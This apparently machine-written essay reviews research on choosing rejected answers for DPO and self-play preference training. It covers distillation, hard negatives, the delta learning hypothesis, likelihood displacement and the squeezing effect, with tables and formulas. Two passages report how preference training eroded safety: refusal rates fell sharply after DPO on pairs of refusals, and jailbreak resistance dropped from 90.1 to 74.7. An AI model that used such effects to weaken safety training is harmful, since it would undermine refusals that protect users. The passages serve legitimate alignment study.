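In a better procedure, a language model listed what a passage must contain to answer the query, then wrote a passage in the collection's style that failed exactly one requirement. These negatives were more useful than the original generated ones, though less similar to the query, with a similarity score of 0.516. Combined with a training penalty that discouraged the search model from separating negatives by source, they raised the TriviaQA score to 59.02. Without any keyword-search negatives, the TriviaQA score was zero even with the improved passages. A high similarity score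 at the start of training evidently doesn't guarantee that a negative will stay difficult.

Other recent results are mixed. In *LLM2IR* (2026), the loss fell to zero after one batch when the model trained without hard negatives, possibly because it could identify positives by their overlapping text. *LoRA Enhanced Contrastive Learning with SAS Vision Transformers* (2026), which used sonar images, found no benefit from choosing the 5,000 pieces of background clutter that looked most like targets over 5,000 random ones. The model already separated its training data almost perfectly, so the hardest training examples were probably unlike the ones it would struggle with in new locations.

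### The argument for a model's own answers

Jin, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Alignment as Retriever Optimization*, carry these ideas over to preference training. They rank rejected answers by difficulty. A random answer to another prompt is the easiest, and a wrong answer that the model itself samples at low temperature, a setting that favours its most probable tokens, is the hardest. They apply the idea to answers that a reward model has ranked. Extended to unfiltered answers, the argument runs as follows:

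1. A model's own answers are probable under the model.
2. Probable negatives give informative gradients.
3. A model therefore learns most from rejecting its own answers.

A sample from a model is usually more probable under that model than an answer of the same length from another source, but this is guaranteed only for the copy of the model that produced the sample. In the three-answer Southampton example, DPO with $\beta=0.1$ would eventually make invented percentages extremely rare in the model's outputs, while 60% of the rejected answers in the dataset would still contain them.

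The claim about gradients holds for Zhang and Stratos's loss, in which a negative's influence grows with its score, but not for DPO. In DPO, every pair starts with a weight of one half, whether the rejected answer is the model's most probable answer or a string of random words. If each answer has its own adjustable score, the log-probability of an answer with probability $\pi$ changes with that score at a rate of $1-\pi$. The rate is 0.4 for an answer the model gives 60% of the time and almost 1 for one it hardly ever gives, so the more probable answer has the smaller gradient. As Goodfellow proved, the gradients from fresh samples also cancel on average.

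However, rejecting a probable answer changes a model's behaviour more than rejecting an improbable one. Halving a probability of 0.6 frees 0.3 for other answers, while halving a probability of one in a million frees almost nothing. This is an advantage of self-generated rejections, but it doesn't determine which answers gain the freed probability.

The conclusion that a model learns most from its own answers also depends on those answers being hard to tell from the chosen ones. In face recognition and search, a hard negative lies close to the anchor or query, where the positive should also be, so the two generally resemble each other. A model's own answer need not resemble the chosen one. *DynamicPO* (2026) assumes that two answers with similar likelihoods typically share meaning or logic. But in the four-answer Southampton example, admitting a lack of data, refusing to discuss transport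 and inventing a survey each had a prior probability of 0.1, despite their different meanings. *HPS* (2025) calls it impractical to get good embeddings of generated answers and defines hardness by closeness in reward instead, yet two answers can earn similar rewards for different reasons.

When a stronger model writes the chosen answer and the model being trained writes the rejected one, the two may be very easy to tell apart. Small differences in the probability of each token multiply into an enormous density ratio over a long answer, so the full text leaves almost no doubt about which model wrote it, even if no single word does. The model being trained can then lower the loss by learning to recognise the stronger model's style, much as the search models learned to recognise generated passages.

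Answers that share most of their wording avoid much of this because the words in their shared opening cancel out of the DPO gradient. An answer's log-probability is a sum over its tokens, so if two answers begin with the same words, the terms for those words are identical and disappear when one log-probability is subtracted from the other. The model learns only from the first token where the answers differ and the tokens after it.

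In *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions*, D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues (2024) varied how similar the chosen and rejected answers were, while always using the model's own answers as the rejected ones. In one dataset, GPT-4 Turbo minimally revised the model's answer to produce the chosen one. In another, it wrote the chosen answer from scratch. The two answers in a pair shared 43% of their distinct tokens with revision and 24% without. The revised pairs gave the best results of the four datasets they tried, and they conclude that the closer contrast was the main reason. Since the model wrote the rejected answers in both datasets, the probability of those answers can't explain the difference.

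Probability and similarity are therefore separate properties. Suppose the chosen answer to the Southampton question is "Buses have historically been the most popular, but I don't have current figures." For a model that usually invents percentages, the rejected answer could be any of these:

| | Similar to the chosen answer | Dissimilar to the chosen answer |
|---|---|---|
| **Probable under the model** | "Buses have historically been the most popular, with 45% of commuters." | A list: cars 55%, public transport 23%, bikes 12%, walking 10% |
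| **Improbable under the model** | "Buses have historically been the least popular, but I don't have current figures." | A recipe for onion soup |

The sentence about 45% of commuters is the best contrast for teaching honesty about figures, because the model might well produce it and it differs from the chosen answer mainly in the invented number. The list is just as typical of the model, but it also differs in format, length and the form of transport it favours, so the model could lower its loss by learning any of these differences.

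The recipe teaches the model almost nothing as a rejected answer, because the model already wouldn't answer a question about transport with a recipe. Reversing the claim about buses gives a precise contrast, but on a point the model rarely gets wrong. Such reversals can still be useful when a model has to judge text that other people wrote. In *Embeddings for Preferences, Not Semantics* (2026), negatives that kept a statement's wording but reversed its stance accounted for most of the gain from difficult training examples.

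Similar answers also carry a risk. Kim and colleagues found that lowering the probability of one answer can lower the probability of others with a similar meaning, which may include the chosen answer.

When a much stronger model writes the chosen answers, a model's own unfiltered answers will usually be probable under that model but dissimilar to the chosen ones. Self-play can make the two more similar over successive rounds, as the model learns to write more like the stronger one. If the model writes both answers, they are more alike from the start. In D'Oosterlinck and colleagues' data, such pairs had an overlap of 39%, close to the overlap for revised answers.

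## Does the model itself write the most useful rejected answers?

A model's own answers are probable under that model, but theory doesn't settle whether rejecting them teaches it more than rejecting answers from elsewhere. Two studies from 2026 tested this by keeping the chosen answers fixed and changing only the source of the rejected ones. In April, Chen and colleagues (who developed SODA, not self-play fine-tuning) reported that a small model was the best source of its own rejected answers. In October, *Smaller Models, Better Rejects* (Cai, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reported that models smaller than the one being trained were better sources. Several researchers worked on both studies.

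### One snapshot of the student's answers

Both studies concern distillation, in which a "student" model learns from the answers of a stronger "teacher". SODA's teacher was GPT-5-Chat, and its prompts were about 192,000 questions from real chatbot conversations. Before any training, the student answered each prompt once. Chen and colleagues then fine-tuned the student on the teacher's answers for up to three epochs. Finally, they ran one epoch of DPO at $\beta=0.1$, with the teacher's answers as chosen and the student's original answers as rejected. They did not check the original answers because they assumed that a model with 3 to 8 billion parameters almost never beats GPT-5-Chat.

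The main argument for using the student's own answers as rejected examples is that training against another model's answers can be wasted. Another model's answer may contain faults that the student doesn't have, and making such an answer less probable changes nothing a user would notice. The student's own answers contain the invented facts and padding that it produces, so every correction applies to a real fault.

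To test this, they replaced the rejected answers with other ones for two student models. GPT-4o rated each student's answers alongside its own, and a score of 50 means the student and GPT-4o did equally well.

| Source of rejected answers | Qwen2.5 3B | Llama 3.2 3B |
|---|---|---|
| The student, before training | 49.2 | 49.1 |
| A student from the other family | 48.0 | 48.2 |
| GPT-4o-mini, deliberately bad | 47.7 | 46.9 |
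| None (imitating the teacher only) | 47.5 | 47.6 |

The deliberately bad answers were cut short and sampled at a high temperature, so they were probably very easy to recognise. Training with them barely improved on imitation alone for Qwen and did slightly worse for Llama. The imitation scores come from an earlier study with the same prompts and teacher. Chen and colleagues didn't run a version that kept imitating the teacher during the last epoch, so we can't tell how much of the gain came from extra training, but this doesn't affect the ranking of the three sources.

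They also tried refreshing the rejected answers partway through DPO. Refreshing at step 100 lowered Qwen's score from 49.2 to 48.5 and Llama's from 49.1 to 48.1. Refreshing at step 200 lowered the scores to 47.8 for Qwen and 47.4 for Llama. They attribute the drops to weaker contrast, because the newer answers are closer to the teacher's.

The first-update formula for DPO suggests a more specific reason: refreshing removes the push away from the older copy and leaves something close to supervised fine-tuning. The students whose answers were refreshed at step 200 did end up within 0.3 points of the imitation scores. The formula doesn't explain why the later refresh did more harm, since those students had trained on the old answers for longer.

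If this is right, much of SODA's advantage comes from moving the student away from the original model. Measurements of Llama 3.1 8B's internal activations fit this explanation. On an index where 1 means identical structure, the final layer after SODA scored 0.44 against the original model, far lower than after imitation.

The same student also scored higher than its teacher on all four test sets, by 51.6 to 49.7 on one. An 8-billion-parameter model probably doesn't give more accurate answers than GPT-5-Chat. But DPO with a small $\beta$ can exaggerate whatever separates the teacher from the old student, and GPT-4o may have preferred the exaggerated answers.

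### Smaller models as the source

Cai and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 students with 7, 14, 32 and 72 billion parameters to write code and solve mathematical problems. For code, they first trained each student to imitate GPT-4o's solutions to 75,752 problems, then trained it with DPO on another 24,248, again with $\beta=0.1$. Every chosen solution passed its unit tests, which are short programs that check whether code gives the right output, and every rejected solution failed at least one.

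As a control, they trained each student further on the chosen solutions alone. The table shows the percentage of solutions that passed on 5,000 new problems, averaged over four samples per problem.

| Student | Chosen solutions only | Own failures, after imitation | Own failures, before imitation | Best smaller model's failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 56.3 | 52.7 | 54.6 | 58.5 |
| 14B | 60.9 | 58.2 | 59.6 | 62.6 |
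| 32B | 64.5 | 63.1 | 63.9 | 65.5 |
| 72B | 65.0 | 65.1 | 65.9 | 67.5 |

In all 18 combinations tested, rejected answers from a Qwen model smaller than the student worked better than both kinds of self-generated rejected answers. For the three smaller students, training against their own failures was worse than using no rejected answers at all. The smaller Qwen models also needed between 1% and 50% of the estimated computation for generating the student's own answers.

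A test that mixed the two sources of rejected solutions makes it less likely that a quirk of one dataset caused the difference. For the 14B student, Cai and colleagues randomly assigned each problem a rejected solution from the student before imitation or from Llama 3.2 1B. As Llama's share rose from zero to 100% in steps of 25 percentage points, the pass rate rose from 59.73% to 61.58%, 62.04%, 62.67% and 63.28%. About half of the improvement came with the first step.

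The advantage depends on the measure. When the 72B student gave only its most probable solution, its pass rate was 68.3% after training on its own earlier failures and 68.1% to 68.6% after training on the smaller models' rejections. The 14B student solved 73.7% of problems at least once in four attempts when trained on its own post-imitation failures, and 73.1% to 74.0% when trained on the smaller models' rejections. So the 14B student trained on its own failures could solve about as many problems, but less reliably. Rejecting its own probable solutions may have spread its probability over a wider variety of attempts, some of them worse.

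The results for mathematics are weaker. On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition-style problems, the 14B student scored 83.2% when trained with a 3B model's rejected answers, compared with 81.3% with its own earlier failures. For the 72B student, rejected answers from three of the four smaller Qwen models gave slightly lower scores than its own failures, which gave 91.8%.

### What the smaller models contribute

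If students learn from specific mistakes, a rejected solution should help much less when it belongs to a different problem. Cai and colleagues tested this by moving the smaller models' solutions to other problems, renaming the main function to suit the new problem and keeping only solutions that failed its tests. In a second version, they also shuffled the pieces of code within each moved solution, which left no working program and no recognisable error. In the last version, they used gibberish of the same length.

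| Student | Chosen solutions only | Gibberish | Moved and shuffled | Moved | Original pairing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 56.30 | 57.37 | 57.90 | 58.65 | 58.53 |
| 14B | 60.89 | 60.92 | 61.65 | 61.97 | 62.63 |
| 32B | 64.50 | 64.52 | 65.20 | 65.25 | 65.53 |
| 72B | 65.00 | 65.24 | 65.69 | 66.36 | 67.53 |

Moving the solutions did not hurt the 7B student, but the 72B student kept only about half of the advantage over gibberish. Shuffled code worked better than gibberish as rejected answers at every size, though some of these differences are only about half a point. Gibberish worked better than the students' own failures from before imitation training for all but the 72B student.

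This is hard to reconcile with the argument for SODA, at least for code, because a shuffled list of variable names and keywords contains no mistake that a particular student could learn to avoid. Cai and colleagues conclude that part of the benefit comes from features common to code in general. Another possibility is that the students learned to avoid words and constructions that small models use more often than GPT-4o does. That would be a source cue that happens to correlate with failing code.

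They also found that sources tended to produce worse students when their rejected solutions were more probable under the reference model, which in these experiments is the student after imitation. To test this with the source held fixed, they drew eight failed solutions per problem and selected for either low or high probability per token. They kept only problems where the selected solutions passed the same fraction of tests and had similar lengths. With failures from a 1.5B model, the 14B student reached 63.14% when trained on less probable rejections and 61.88% when trained on more probable ones. Less probable rejections gave better results for all five sources, by 0.45 to 1.26 points.

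But probability explains only a small part of the gap between sources. When Cai and colleagues selected the 14B student's less probable failures, these averaged a log-probability of $-0.36$ per token under the reference. The 1.5B model's more probable failures averaged $-0.24$. Although the 1.5B model's failures were the more probable of the two sets, they produced the better student, by 61.9% to 59.9%, so something else about the student's own failures made them less useful.

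Likelihood displacement doesn't explain the ranking either. In the 14B runs, the chosen solutions lost probability with every source of rejected answers. Their average log-probability fell by 10.2 with rejected answers from the 3B model and by 6.8 with the student's own failures after imitation, yet the 3B model's answers produced the better student.

### The transfer score

Cai and colleagues based these experiments on a simplified model of DPO. Let $\phi(x,y)$ be the gradient of an answer's log-probability at the start of DPO, which is the direction in parameter space that makes the answer more probable. Let $\hat g$ be the direction that improves performance on the task fastest. They compare each rejected answer with a baseline such as gibberish, whose average gradient for the same prompt is $\bar\phi_0(x)$. The answer's transfer score is

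$$k(x,y) = \hat g\cdot\big(\bar\phi_0(x)-\phi(x,y)\big)$$

DPO moves the model against the gradient of the rejected answer, so a positive score means that the first update goes further in the useful direction when this answer is rejected instead of a baseline one.

Two numbers summarise a source's scores. The first, $a$, is their average absolute value. The second, $c$, is the fraction of their total absolute value that comes from negative scores. The average score is then $a(1-2c)$. For example, if four rejected answers score 3, 1, 1 and $-1$, then $a=1.5$ and $c=1/6$, so the average score is 1.

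This average determines the first update's advantage over the baseline exactly. To extend the result to a whole training run, Cai and colleagues prove that

$$\text{gain} \;\geq\; \frac{\beta\,\tau\,\lVert g\rVert}{2}\,a(1-2c) \;-\; E$$

The gain is the difference in final performance, $\tau$ is the sum of all the step sizes, and $\lVert g\rVert$ measures how quickly performance improves along $\hat g$. The correction $E$ accounts for changes during training in the weights on the pairs and in the effect of each further step on performance. It grows with the square of $\tau$, while the first term grows in proportion to $\tau$, so a source with a positive average score is certain to beat the baseline if training is short enough.

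In practice, nobody can calculate $a$ and $c$ without already knowing which direction improves performance, and Cai and colleagues didn't estimate them. The bound is also useless if $E$ is larger than the first term, which may well happen in a real training run. The theory predicts that a mixture's average score changes in proportion to its ingredients, and the mixture test loosely fits that prediction. But Cai and colleagues couldn't have used the theory to predict that small models would write the most useful rejected answers.

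Their coding example better explains why a strong model's failures might teach it little. A function should return the largest number in a list. One wrong solution returns the smallest number. Another finds the largest number but never returns anything below zero, so it fails only when every number is negative. Rejecting the first solution teaches the student to look for the largest number, and does so twice as strongly as rejecting irrelevant text. Rejecting the second teaches the student only to drop the limit at zero. It doesn't teach the student to look for the largest number, because the chosen solution does that too and the shared part cancels.

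Which rejected answer is better depends on what the student still gets wrong. If it already looks for the largest number, the near miss is more useful. Near misses can't be poor teaching material in general, because *Cross-Behavior Policy Optimization* (2026) found them helpful on mathematics, though with a different training objective. Compared with using no rejected solutions, near misses raised the average score by 2.02 points, while clearly invalid solutions lowered it by 0.52.

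### Can both results hold?

In both studies, the student's answers from before imitation were better rejected examples than its newer ones, as we would expect from the formula for older copies. Cai and colleagues found this at all four sizes. The studies' results differ on whether another model's answers can be better still.

The student's size probably isn't the reason. Chen and colleagues warn that their method may fail for students of about 72 billion parameters and above, whose answers can rival the teacher's. But if size were the reason, the smaller models' advantage over the student's pre-imitation answers should grow with the student's size. It was largest for the 7B student, at about 4 points, and fell to about 1.7 for the two largest students, so size could explain the result only if the trend reverses below 7B. Unit tests had also removed any solution good enough to rival the teacher's.

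That filtering is a bigger difference. Suppose a student solves a problem in 60% of its attempts. Its average log-probability gradient over all fresh attempts is zero, so the average over failures must be $-0.6/0.4=-1.5$ times the average over successes. Rejecting only the failures therefore pushes the student towards its own successful solutions at the first update. SODA doesn't filter the answers, so fresh ones would carry no such information. The experiments found a student's own answers more useful for conversation than for code, although this difference should have favoured code. Perhaps a strong student's failures share so much code with its successes that training can't suppress the failures without also suppressing the successes.

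Imitation also lasted longer in SODA, up to three epochs compared with one. By the time DPO began, SODA's saved answers may have been quite improbable under the reference model, like the smaller models' solutions in the code experiments. But an unrelated model's answers did worse, and they were probably even less probable under the reference model, so improbability can't be the whole explanation.

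How the two studies measure success may matter most. Style doesn't affect unit test results, but it probably affects GPT-4o's ratings. Moving away from a small model's habits towards GPT-5-Chat's could therefore raise ratings without making the answers more correct. Two other studies with AI judges also support training against the model's own answers. *Boosting Direct Preference Optimization with Penalization* (Sun, 2026) added a penalty on the reference model's most probable answer, which applies only while the chosen answer is less probable than the rejected one. This raised win rates on AlpacaEval 2 by about 5% in relative terms. Pan and colleagues replaced a tenth of their data with pairs whose rejected answers came from the model itself, and the AlpacaEval score rose from 34.5 to 39.4.

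The division between judges and tests isn't absolute, though, since accuracy on school mathematics rose from 80.8% to 82.2% in the same experiment by Pan and colleagues.

The two studies also tested almost entirely different alternatives to the student's own answers. SODA compared them with answers from a student of another family and with deliberately spoiled text, while the code experiments used answers from smaller models. A much more direct test would use a 0.5B model's answers for SODA's 3B students, or answers from an equally large model of another family for the code students. For now, a student's old answers look like a reasonable source of rejected answers for training chatbots that a model will judge, but a poor one for code.

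### How much the rejected answer matters

Pan and colleagues found further evidence that rejected answers matter less than chosen ones. They scored answers with a reward model and built datasets that varied the quality of the chosen answers separately from the gap in score between chosen and rejected answers. Improving the chosen answers while keeping the gap roughly constant raised the AlpacaEval score by 7.1 to 8.7 points. Widening the gap by changing only the rejected answers raised it by 0.8 to 1.4 points.

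In the code experiments, by contrast, the 7B student's pass rate ranged from 52.7% to 58.5% depending on the source of the rejected solutions, with the chosen ones fixed. Further training on the chosen solutions alone had raised the pass rate by only 0.7 points. The benchmarks aren't comparable, but rejected answers can clearly matter a good deal.

Geng and colleagues also question how much the quality of the chosen answers matters. Their delta learning hypothesis is that a model can learn from the difference between two answers even when both are worse than its own. They started from the same Tülu 3 8B model as Pan and colleagues, which averaged 57.2 on 11 benchmarks. DPO with Qwen2.5 3B's answers as chosen and Qwen2.5 1.5B's as rejected raised the average to 63.4. Training on the original Tülu 3 preference data, which relied on much stronger models and a GPT-4o judge, gave 63.0.

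Across 21 pairings of Qwen models, performance improved as the quality gap between chosen and rejected answers widened, then levelled off at a gap of about 0.55 on a five-point scale. Better chosen answers helped until they came from a model about as good as the model being trained, but further improvements added little.

Much of this disagreement comes from the choice of benchmark. When Pan and colleagues improved the chosen answers in UltraFeedback from low to best quality, the model gained a lot on AlpacaEval but only 1.1 points in school mathematics and 0.9 in instruction following. The quality of the chosen answers seems to matter most on benchmarks scored by a judge model, such as AlpacaEval.

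In another experiment, Geng and colleagues used a model's own answers as the chosen examples. Llama 3.1 8B started with an average of 63.9 on eight benchmarks. Training it to prefer its own answers to those of Llama 3.2 3B raised the average to 64.3, while training it with the labels reversed lowered the average to 63.2. These changes are small, but they suggest that the usefulness of a model's answers as training data depends on the answers they are paired with.

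Geng and colleagues prove a version of their hypothesis for logistic regression, a simple classifier that divides points into two groups with a plane. Each classifier is a vector, and its accuracy depends only on the angle between that vector and the correct one. If a student learns to prefer one teacher's labels to another's, its average update points in the direction

$$\frac{\theta_c}{\lVert\theta_c\rVert}-\frac{\theta_r}{\lVert\theta_r\rVert}$$

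where $\theta_c$ is the teacher behind the chosen labels and $\theta_r$ is the teacher behind the rejected ones. Suppose their accuracies are 70% and 60%. The cosines of their angles with the correct vector are then 0.59 and 0.31, so subtracting one from the other leaves a direction that points partly towards the correct answer. This can improve even a student that is already 80% accurate, as long as its errors are mostly unrelated to the teachers' and training stops in time.

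When the rejected labels are the student's own, the same formula subtracts the student's direction from its vector. This shortens the vector without turning it, and the student's accuracy depends only on the vector's direction. So at first the student learns only from the chosen labels, as in supervised fine-tuning.

Later steps differ because the rejected labels stay fixed. The weight on the student's original direction shrinks to zero and then becomes negative. For an 80% accurate student and a 90% accurate teacher with unrelated errors, accuracy rises to about 91%, then returns to 90% when the student's vector lines up with the teacher's. If training runs 50% longer, accuracy falls to 84%. Like DPO on a fixed set of self-generated rejections, this small model first imitates the teacher and then overshoots.

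### When both answers are wrong

In *Decomposing the Delta*, Lee, Zhou and colleagues (2026) asked whether models learn from differences in correctness at all. They used a 4-billion-parameter Nemotron model to generate solutions to 3,500 mathematical problems, then trained an 8-billion-parameter one on those solutions. The chosen and rejected solutions could each be right or wrong, which gave four datasets. The larger model's average score on mathematics rose from about 71.1% to 73.0% when correct solutions were chosen over wrong ones, and to 71.9% when both were wrong. It even rose when wrong solutions were chosen over correct ones.

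Lee and colleagues conclude that much of what the model learns concerns the quality of the reasoning and not just the final answer. Some further evidence comes from another dataset, in which a judge model rated each solution on five qualities, including whether each step followed from the last. The model learned about as much from the 5,000 pairs with the largest differences in these ratings as from all 16,500, and differences in how well the steps followed were the most consistently useful.

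But the four-way experiment supports that conclusion less than it seems. When both solutions are wrong and come from the same model, there is no obvious difference between the chosen and rejected ones. If the labels were effectively random, the two sets would have the same distribution and the average contrast between them would be zero, however good or bad the reasoning. Some of the gain may therefore come from DPO training in general, or from chance. Training on the same pairs with shuffled labels would help test this. A similar control in the bold-heading experiment by Geng and colleagues had almost no effect.

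The source of the chosen answers mattered more for unfamiliar subjects. Lee and colleagues kept a 3B model's solutions as the rejected answers and took the chosen answers from increasingly capable models. Mathematics scores barely changed, but scores on science and programming, which weren't in the training data, kept improving.

### Ability and values

Nearly all of these results concern ability, such as passing unit tests or solving competition problems, rather than a preference for honesty or care. GPT-4o's ratings in SODA come closer because they cover helpfulness, relevance, accuracy and detail, but a model can earn a high rating for a confident answer that GPT-4o fails to check. TruthfulQA is the closest to a measure of honesty. When Pan and colleagues mixed in the model's own rejected answers, the model's TruthfulQA score fell from 58.6 to 56.7, while its AlpacaEval score rose.

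In safety tests by Geng and colleagues, the Tülu model scored 90.1 before preference training on resisting jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. Training on the pairs from Qwen2.5 3B and 1.5B lowered this score to 74.7, even though it raised the model's general average by more than six points. The model's tendency to refuse openly unsafe requests hardly changed.

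Geng and colleagues suggest that the model learned this weakness from the contrast, since Qwen2.5 3B is easier to jailbreak than Qwen2.5 1.5B. That can't be the only cause, because training on pairs from Llama 3.2 3B and Llama 3.2 1B also lowered the score, to 82.0, even though the 3B model is the harder of those two to jailbreak. Geng and colleagues think the prompts may be partly responsible, because the model has little chance to learn safety from either answer when the prompts rarely test it.

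## When the rejected answer was already acceptable

Self-play fine-tuning rejects every answer the model writes, good or bad. This may do little harm to a weak model, but developers usually apply preference training to models that already answer most prompts acceptably. Suppose a model replies that buses have historically been popular in Southampton and that it lacks current figures. If the chosen answer is a teacher's and says the same thing, the model's answer is rejected even though nothing is wrong with it. Such false negatives become more common as the model improves.

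### Subtracting the false negatives

The same problem arises in contrastive learning from unlabelled images, where the negatives are other images picked at random. Some of the negatives for a photograph of a dog will also show dogs. Chuang, Robinson and colleagues call this sampling bias in *Debiased Contrastive Learning* (2020). In CIFAR-10, which has ten equally common classes, about one in ten random negatives belongs to the same class as the image it is compared with.

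Their correction starts from the fact that the dataset is a mixture. Let $\tau$ be the probability that a random image belongs to the anchor's class, $p^+$ the distribution of images in that class, and $p^-$ the distribution of all the others. Then $p = \tau p^+ + (1-\tau)p^-$, and rearranging gives

$$p^-(u) = \frac{p(u)-\tau\,p^+(u)}{1-\tau}$$

This lets the loss subtract the expected contribution of false negatives without identifying them individually. The loss depends on the average of $\exp(\text{similarity})$ over the negatives. Suppose that average is 5 for images of the anchor's class and 1 for other images, with $\tau=0.1$. Random negatives then average $0.1\times5+0.9\times1=1.4$. Subtracting the same-class contribution, $0.1\times5=0.5$, and dividing by 0.9 gives 1, the correct average for true negatives. In practice, altered copies of the anchor stand in for other images of its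 class.

The correction raised SimCLR's accuracy on STL10 by 4.26 percentage points. On ImageNet-100, where a hundred classes make false negatives rarer, it raised the accuracy of another contrastive method from 73.6% to 74.6%. Robinson and colleagues found that hard negatives also worked best on STL10 when combined with the correction. Chuang and colleagues use the same $\tau$ for every image, a weakness that *Sample-Specific Debiasing for Better Image-Text Models* (2023) addresses by using a separate rate for each example. *Contrastive Learning with Negative Sampling Correction* (2024) builds its correction on positive-unlabelled learning, which treats the supposed negatives as unlabelled examples, a description that also fits a model's unfiltered answers.

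The subtraction could work for language models too, but only if the model's good answers are distributed like the chosen ones, and answers from two different models are rarely distributed alike. In the three-answer Southampton example, suppose that naming buses (30% of the model's answers) and giving the disclaimer (10%) are both acceptable, so $\tau=0.4$. If a careful teacher gives these two answers in the same three-to-one proportion, subtracting 0.4 times the teacher's distribution correctly leaves only the invented percentages. But if the teacher always gives the disclaimer, the subtraction leaves buses among the bad answers and gives the disclaimer a negative probability.

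With $\beta=1$ and unlimited data, rejecting acceptable answers would do no harm, because DPO on unfiltered rejections would still reach the teacher's distribution. But with $\beta=0.1$, if the old model gives an acceptable answer 30% of the time and the teacher gives it 20% of the time, DPO multiplies that answer's weight by $(2/3)^{10}$, or about 0.017. A harmless difference in frequency therefore nearly eliminates the answer.

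### How rejecting one answer lowers another

Rejecting a good answer can also cause likelihood displacement, in which the chosen answer loses probability too. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, traced this effect to features the two answers share.

Before each token, a language model condenses the prompt and the text so far into a vector $h$, the hidden embedding. Every token in the vocabulary has a vector $W$ of its own, and its score is the inner product $W\cdot h$. A function called the softmax turns the scores into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing by their sum. If both answers are single tokens, DPO moves $h$ in the direction $W_c-W_r$, and the score of any token $z$ therefore changes in proportion to

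$$W_z\cdot(W_c-W_r)$$

Suppose a model is trained to prefer "No" to "Never", and the token vectors have two features, disagreement and emphasis. In this made-up example, the vector for "No" is $(1,0)$ and the vector for "Never" is $(2,1)$. If the token vectors stay fixed, each training step moves $h$ by $(1,0)-(2,1)=(-1,-1)$.

| Token | Vector | Change in score per step | Probability at start | After one step | After two steps |
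|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No (chosen) | (1, 0) | −1 | 0.80 | 0.52 | 0.13 |
| Never (rejected) | (2, 1) | −3 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| Yes | (−1, 0) | +1 | 0.10 | 0.48 | 0.87 |

"Never" is a stronger form of "No", so training the model away from it makes the model disagree less in general. The score gap between "No" and "Never" grows by two at every step, and the loss keeps falling even as the model starts to answer "Yes".

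Razin and colleagues produced this effect in real models. They used prompts that ask whether the model agrees with a statement, fine-tuned each model to give the preferred reply, and then ran DPO on one prompt at a time. When they trained OLMo 1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the average probability of "No" over ten prompts fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01, and variants of "Yes" were among the tokens that gained most. Training Llama 3 8B to prefer "Sure" to "Yes" raised the probabilities of "Maybe", "No" and "Never".

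A large fall in the preferred answer's probability can do little harm if the probability moves to similar answers. When Llama was trained to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to 0.03, but the answers that gained most were the same word with different spacing or capitals. Razin and colleagues call such cases benign, and call cases where the probability moves to much worse answers catastrophic.

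For longer answers, they measure similarity with the centered hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score. If $H_c$ is the sum of the hidden embeddings along the chosen answer and $H_r$ is the sum along the rejected one, the score is

$$\text{CHES} = H_c\cdot H_r - \lVert H_c\rVert^2$$

To test it, they trained models on sets of 512 UltraFeedback pairs with different CHES scores. Chosen answers lost more probability in sets with higher scores and gained probability in sets with low scores. Edit distance, which counts the changes needed to turn one text into the other, did not predict these losses. The finding doesn't contradict D'Oosterlinck and colleagues, whose minimally revised pairs worked best, because two answers can share much of their wording without having a high CHES score.

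Some displacement may be unavoidable when the reference model writes the chosen answers. *Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* (2026) reviews an argument that DPO must lower the average log-probability of those answers, because the average log-ratio equals a negative KL divergence. This is correct if the chosen answers are typical samples from the reference model. A model already gives its own samples the highest average log-probability that any distribution can, so any change to its distribution lowers that average. When a teacher writes the chosen answers, the argument doesn't apply, and a fall like the one SPIN produced on Mistral needs another explanation.

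### A model that learned to refuse less

Razin and colleagues then tested whether displacement could undo safety training. They tried to make Gemma 2B IT and Llama 3 8B Instruct, which already refused most unsafe requests, refuse more. Each model wrote two answers to every prompt in SORRY-Bench, a collection of unsafe requests. A judge model labelled each answer as a refusal or not, and refusals were preferred over non-refusals. If both answers were of the same kind, a reward model chose the preferred one.

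Because the models were already fairly safe, both answers were refusals for over 70% of the prompts. In those pairs the rejected answer was a false negative, at least for teaching refusal. DPO lowered the refusal rate on the training prompts from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma and from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama. The rates on held-out prompts fell by similar amounts. Nothing in the training rewarded helpfulness, so a trade-off between safety and helpfulness can't explain the drop.

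The way the reward model ranked refusals probably didn't cause the damage either, since breaking ties at random gave similar results. Randomly labelled pairs should not push the models in any particular direction on average, so the damage presumably built up as the models fitted individual pairs.

Most of the chosen answers were refusals, yet the models came to refuse less. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that a model absorbs whatever value its chosen answers express. When both answers in a pair are refusals, the contrast between them contains almost no information about whether to refuse, and training could suppress the features of refusal that they share.

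As a remedy, Razin and colleagues kept only the 5% of pairs with the lowest CHES scores, adjusted for length because long rejected answers tend to score higher. Training on these pairs raised the refusal rates. Keeping up to 15% worked about as well, but the rates fell again when they kept more. Mixed pairs, with one refusal and one non-refusal, tended to have lower scores than pairs with two refusals or two non-refusals, so the filter also favored pairs with meaningful labels. Comparing it with a filter that keeps every mixed pair would show how much of the benefit comes from clear labels and how much from dissimilar embeddings.

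Razin and colleagues found that refusal rates dropped not only after training on pairs of refusals but also after separate training on pairs in which neither answer refused. The latter pairs have the opposite defect, since even the chosen answer complies with an unsafe request.

### The squeezing effect

Probability can also move to the wrong answers even when the answers aren't similar. Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, showed that lowering the probability of an already improbable answer moves probability towards the model's most probable answer. They call this the squeezing effect, and it follows from the softmax.

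Suppose training lowers only the log-probability of a rejected answer $r$, and each answer has its own score. With step size $\eta$, the scores change by

$$\Delta z_r = -\eta\,(1-p_r), \qquad \Delta z_i = +\eta\,p_i \quad \text{for every other answer } i$$

Every other answer's score rises in proportion to its current probability, so the most probable of them gains the most. One step with $\eta=1$ from the Southampton model gives these results.

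| Answer | Before | After rejecting invented percentages | After rejecting the disclaimer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invents percentages | 0.60 | 0.44 | 0.71 |
| Names buses, without figures | 0.30 | 0.44 | 0.26 |
| Opens by admitting it lacks current data | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.03 |

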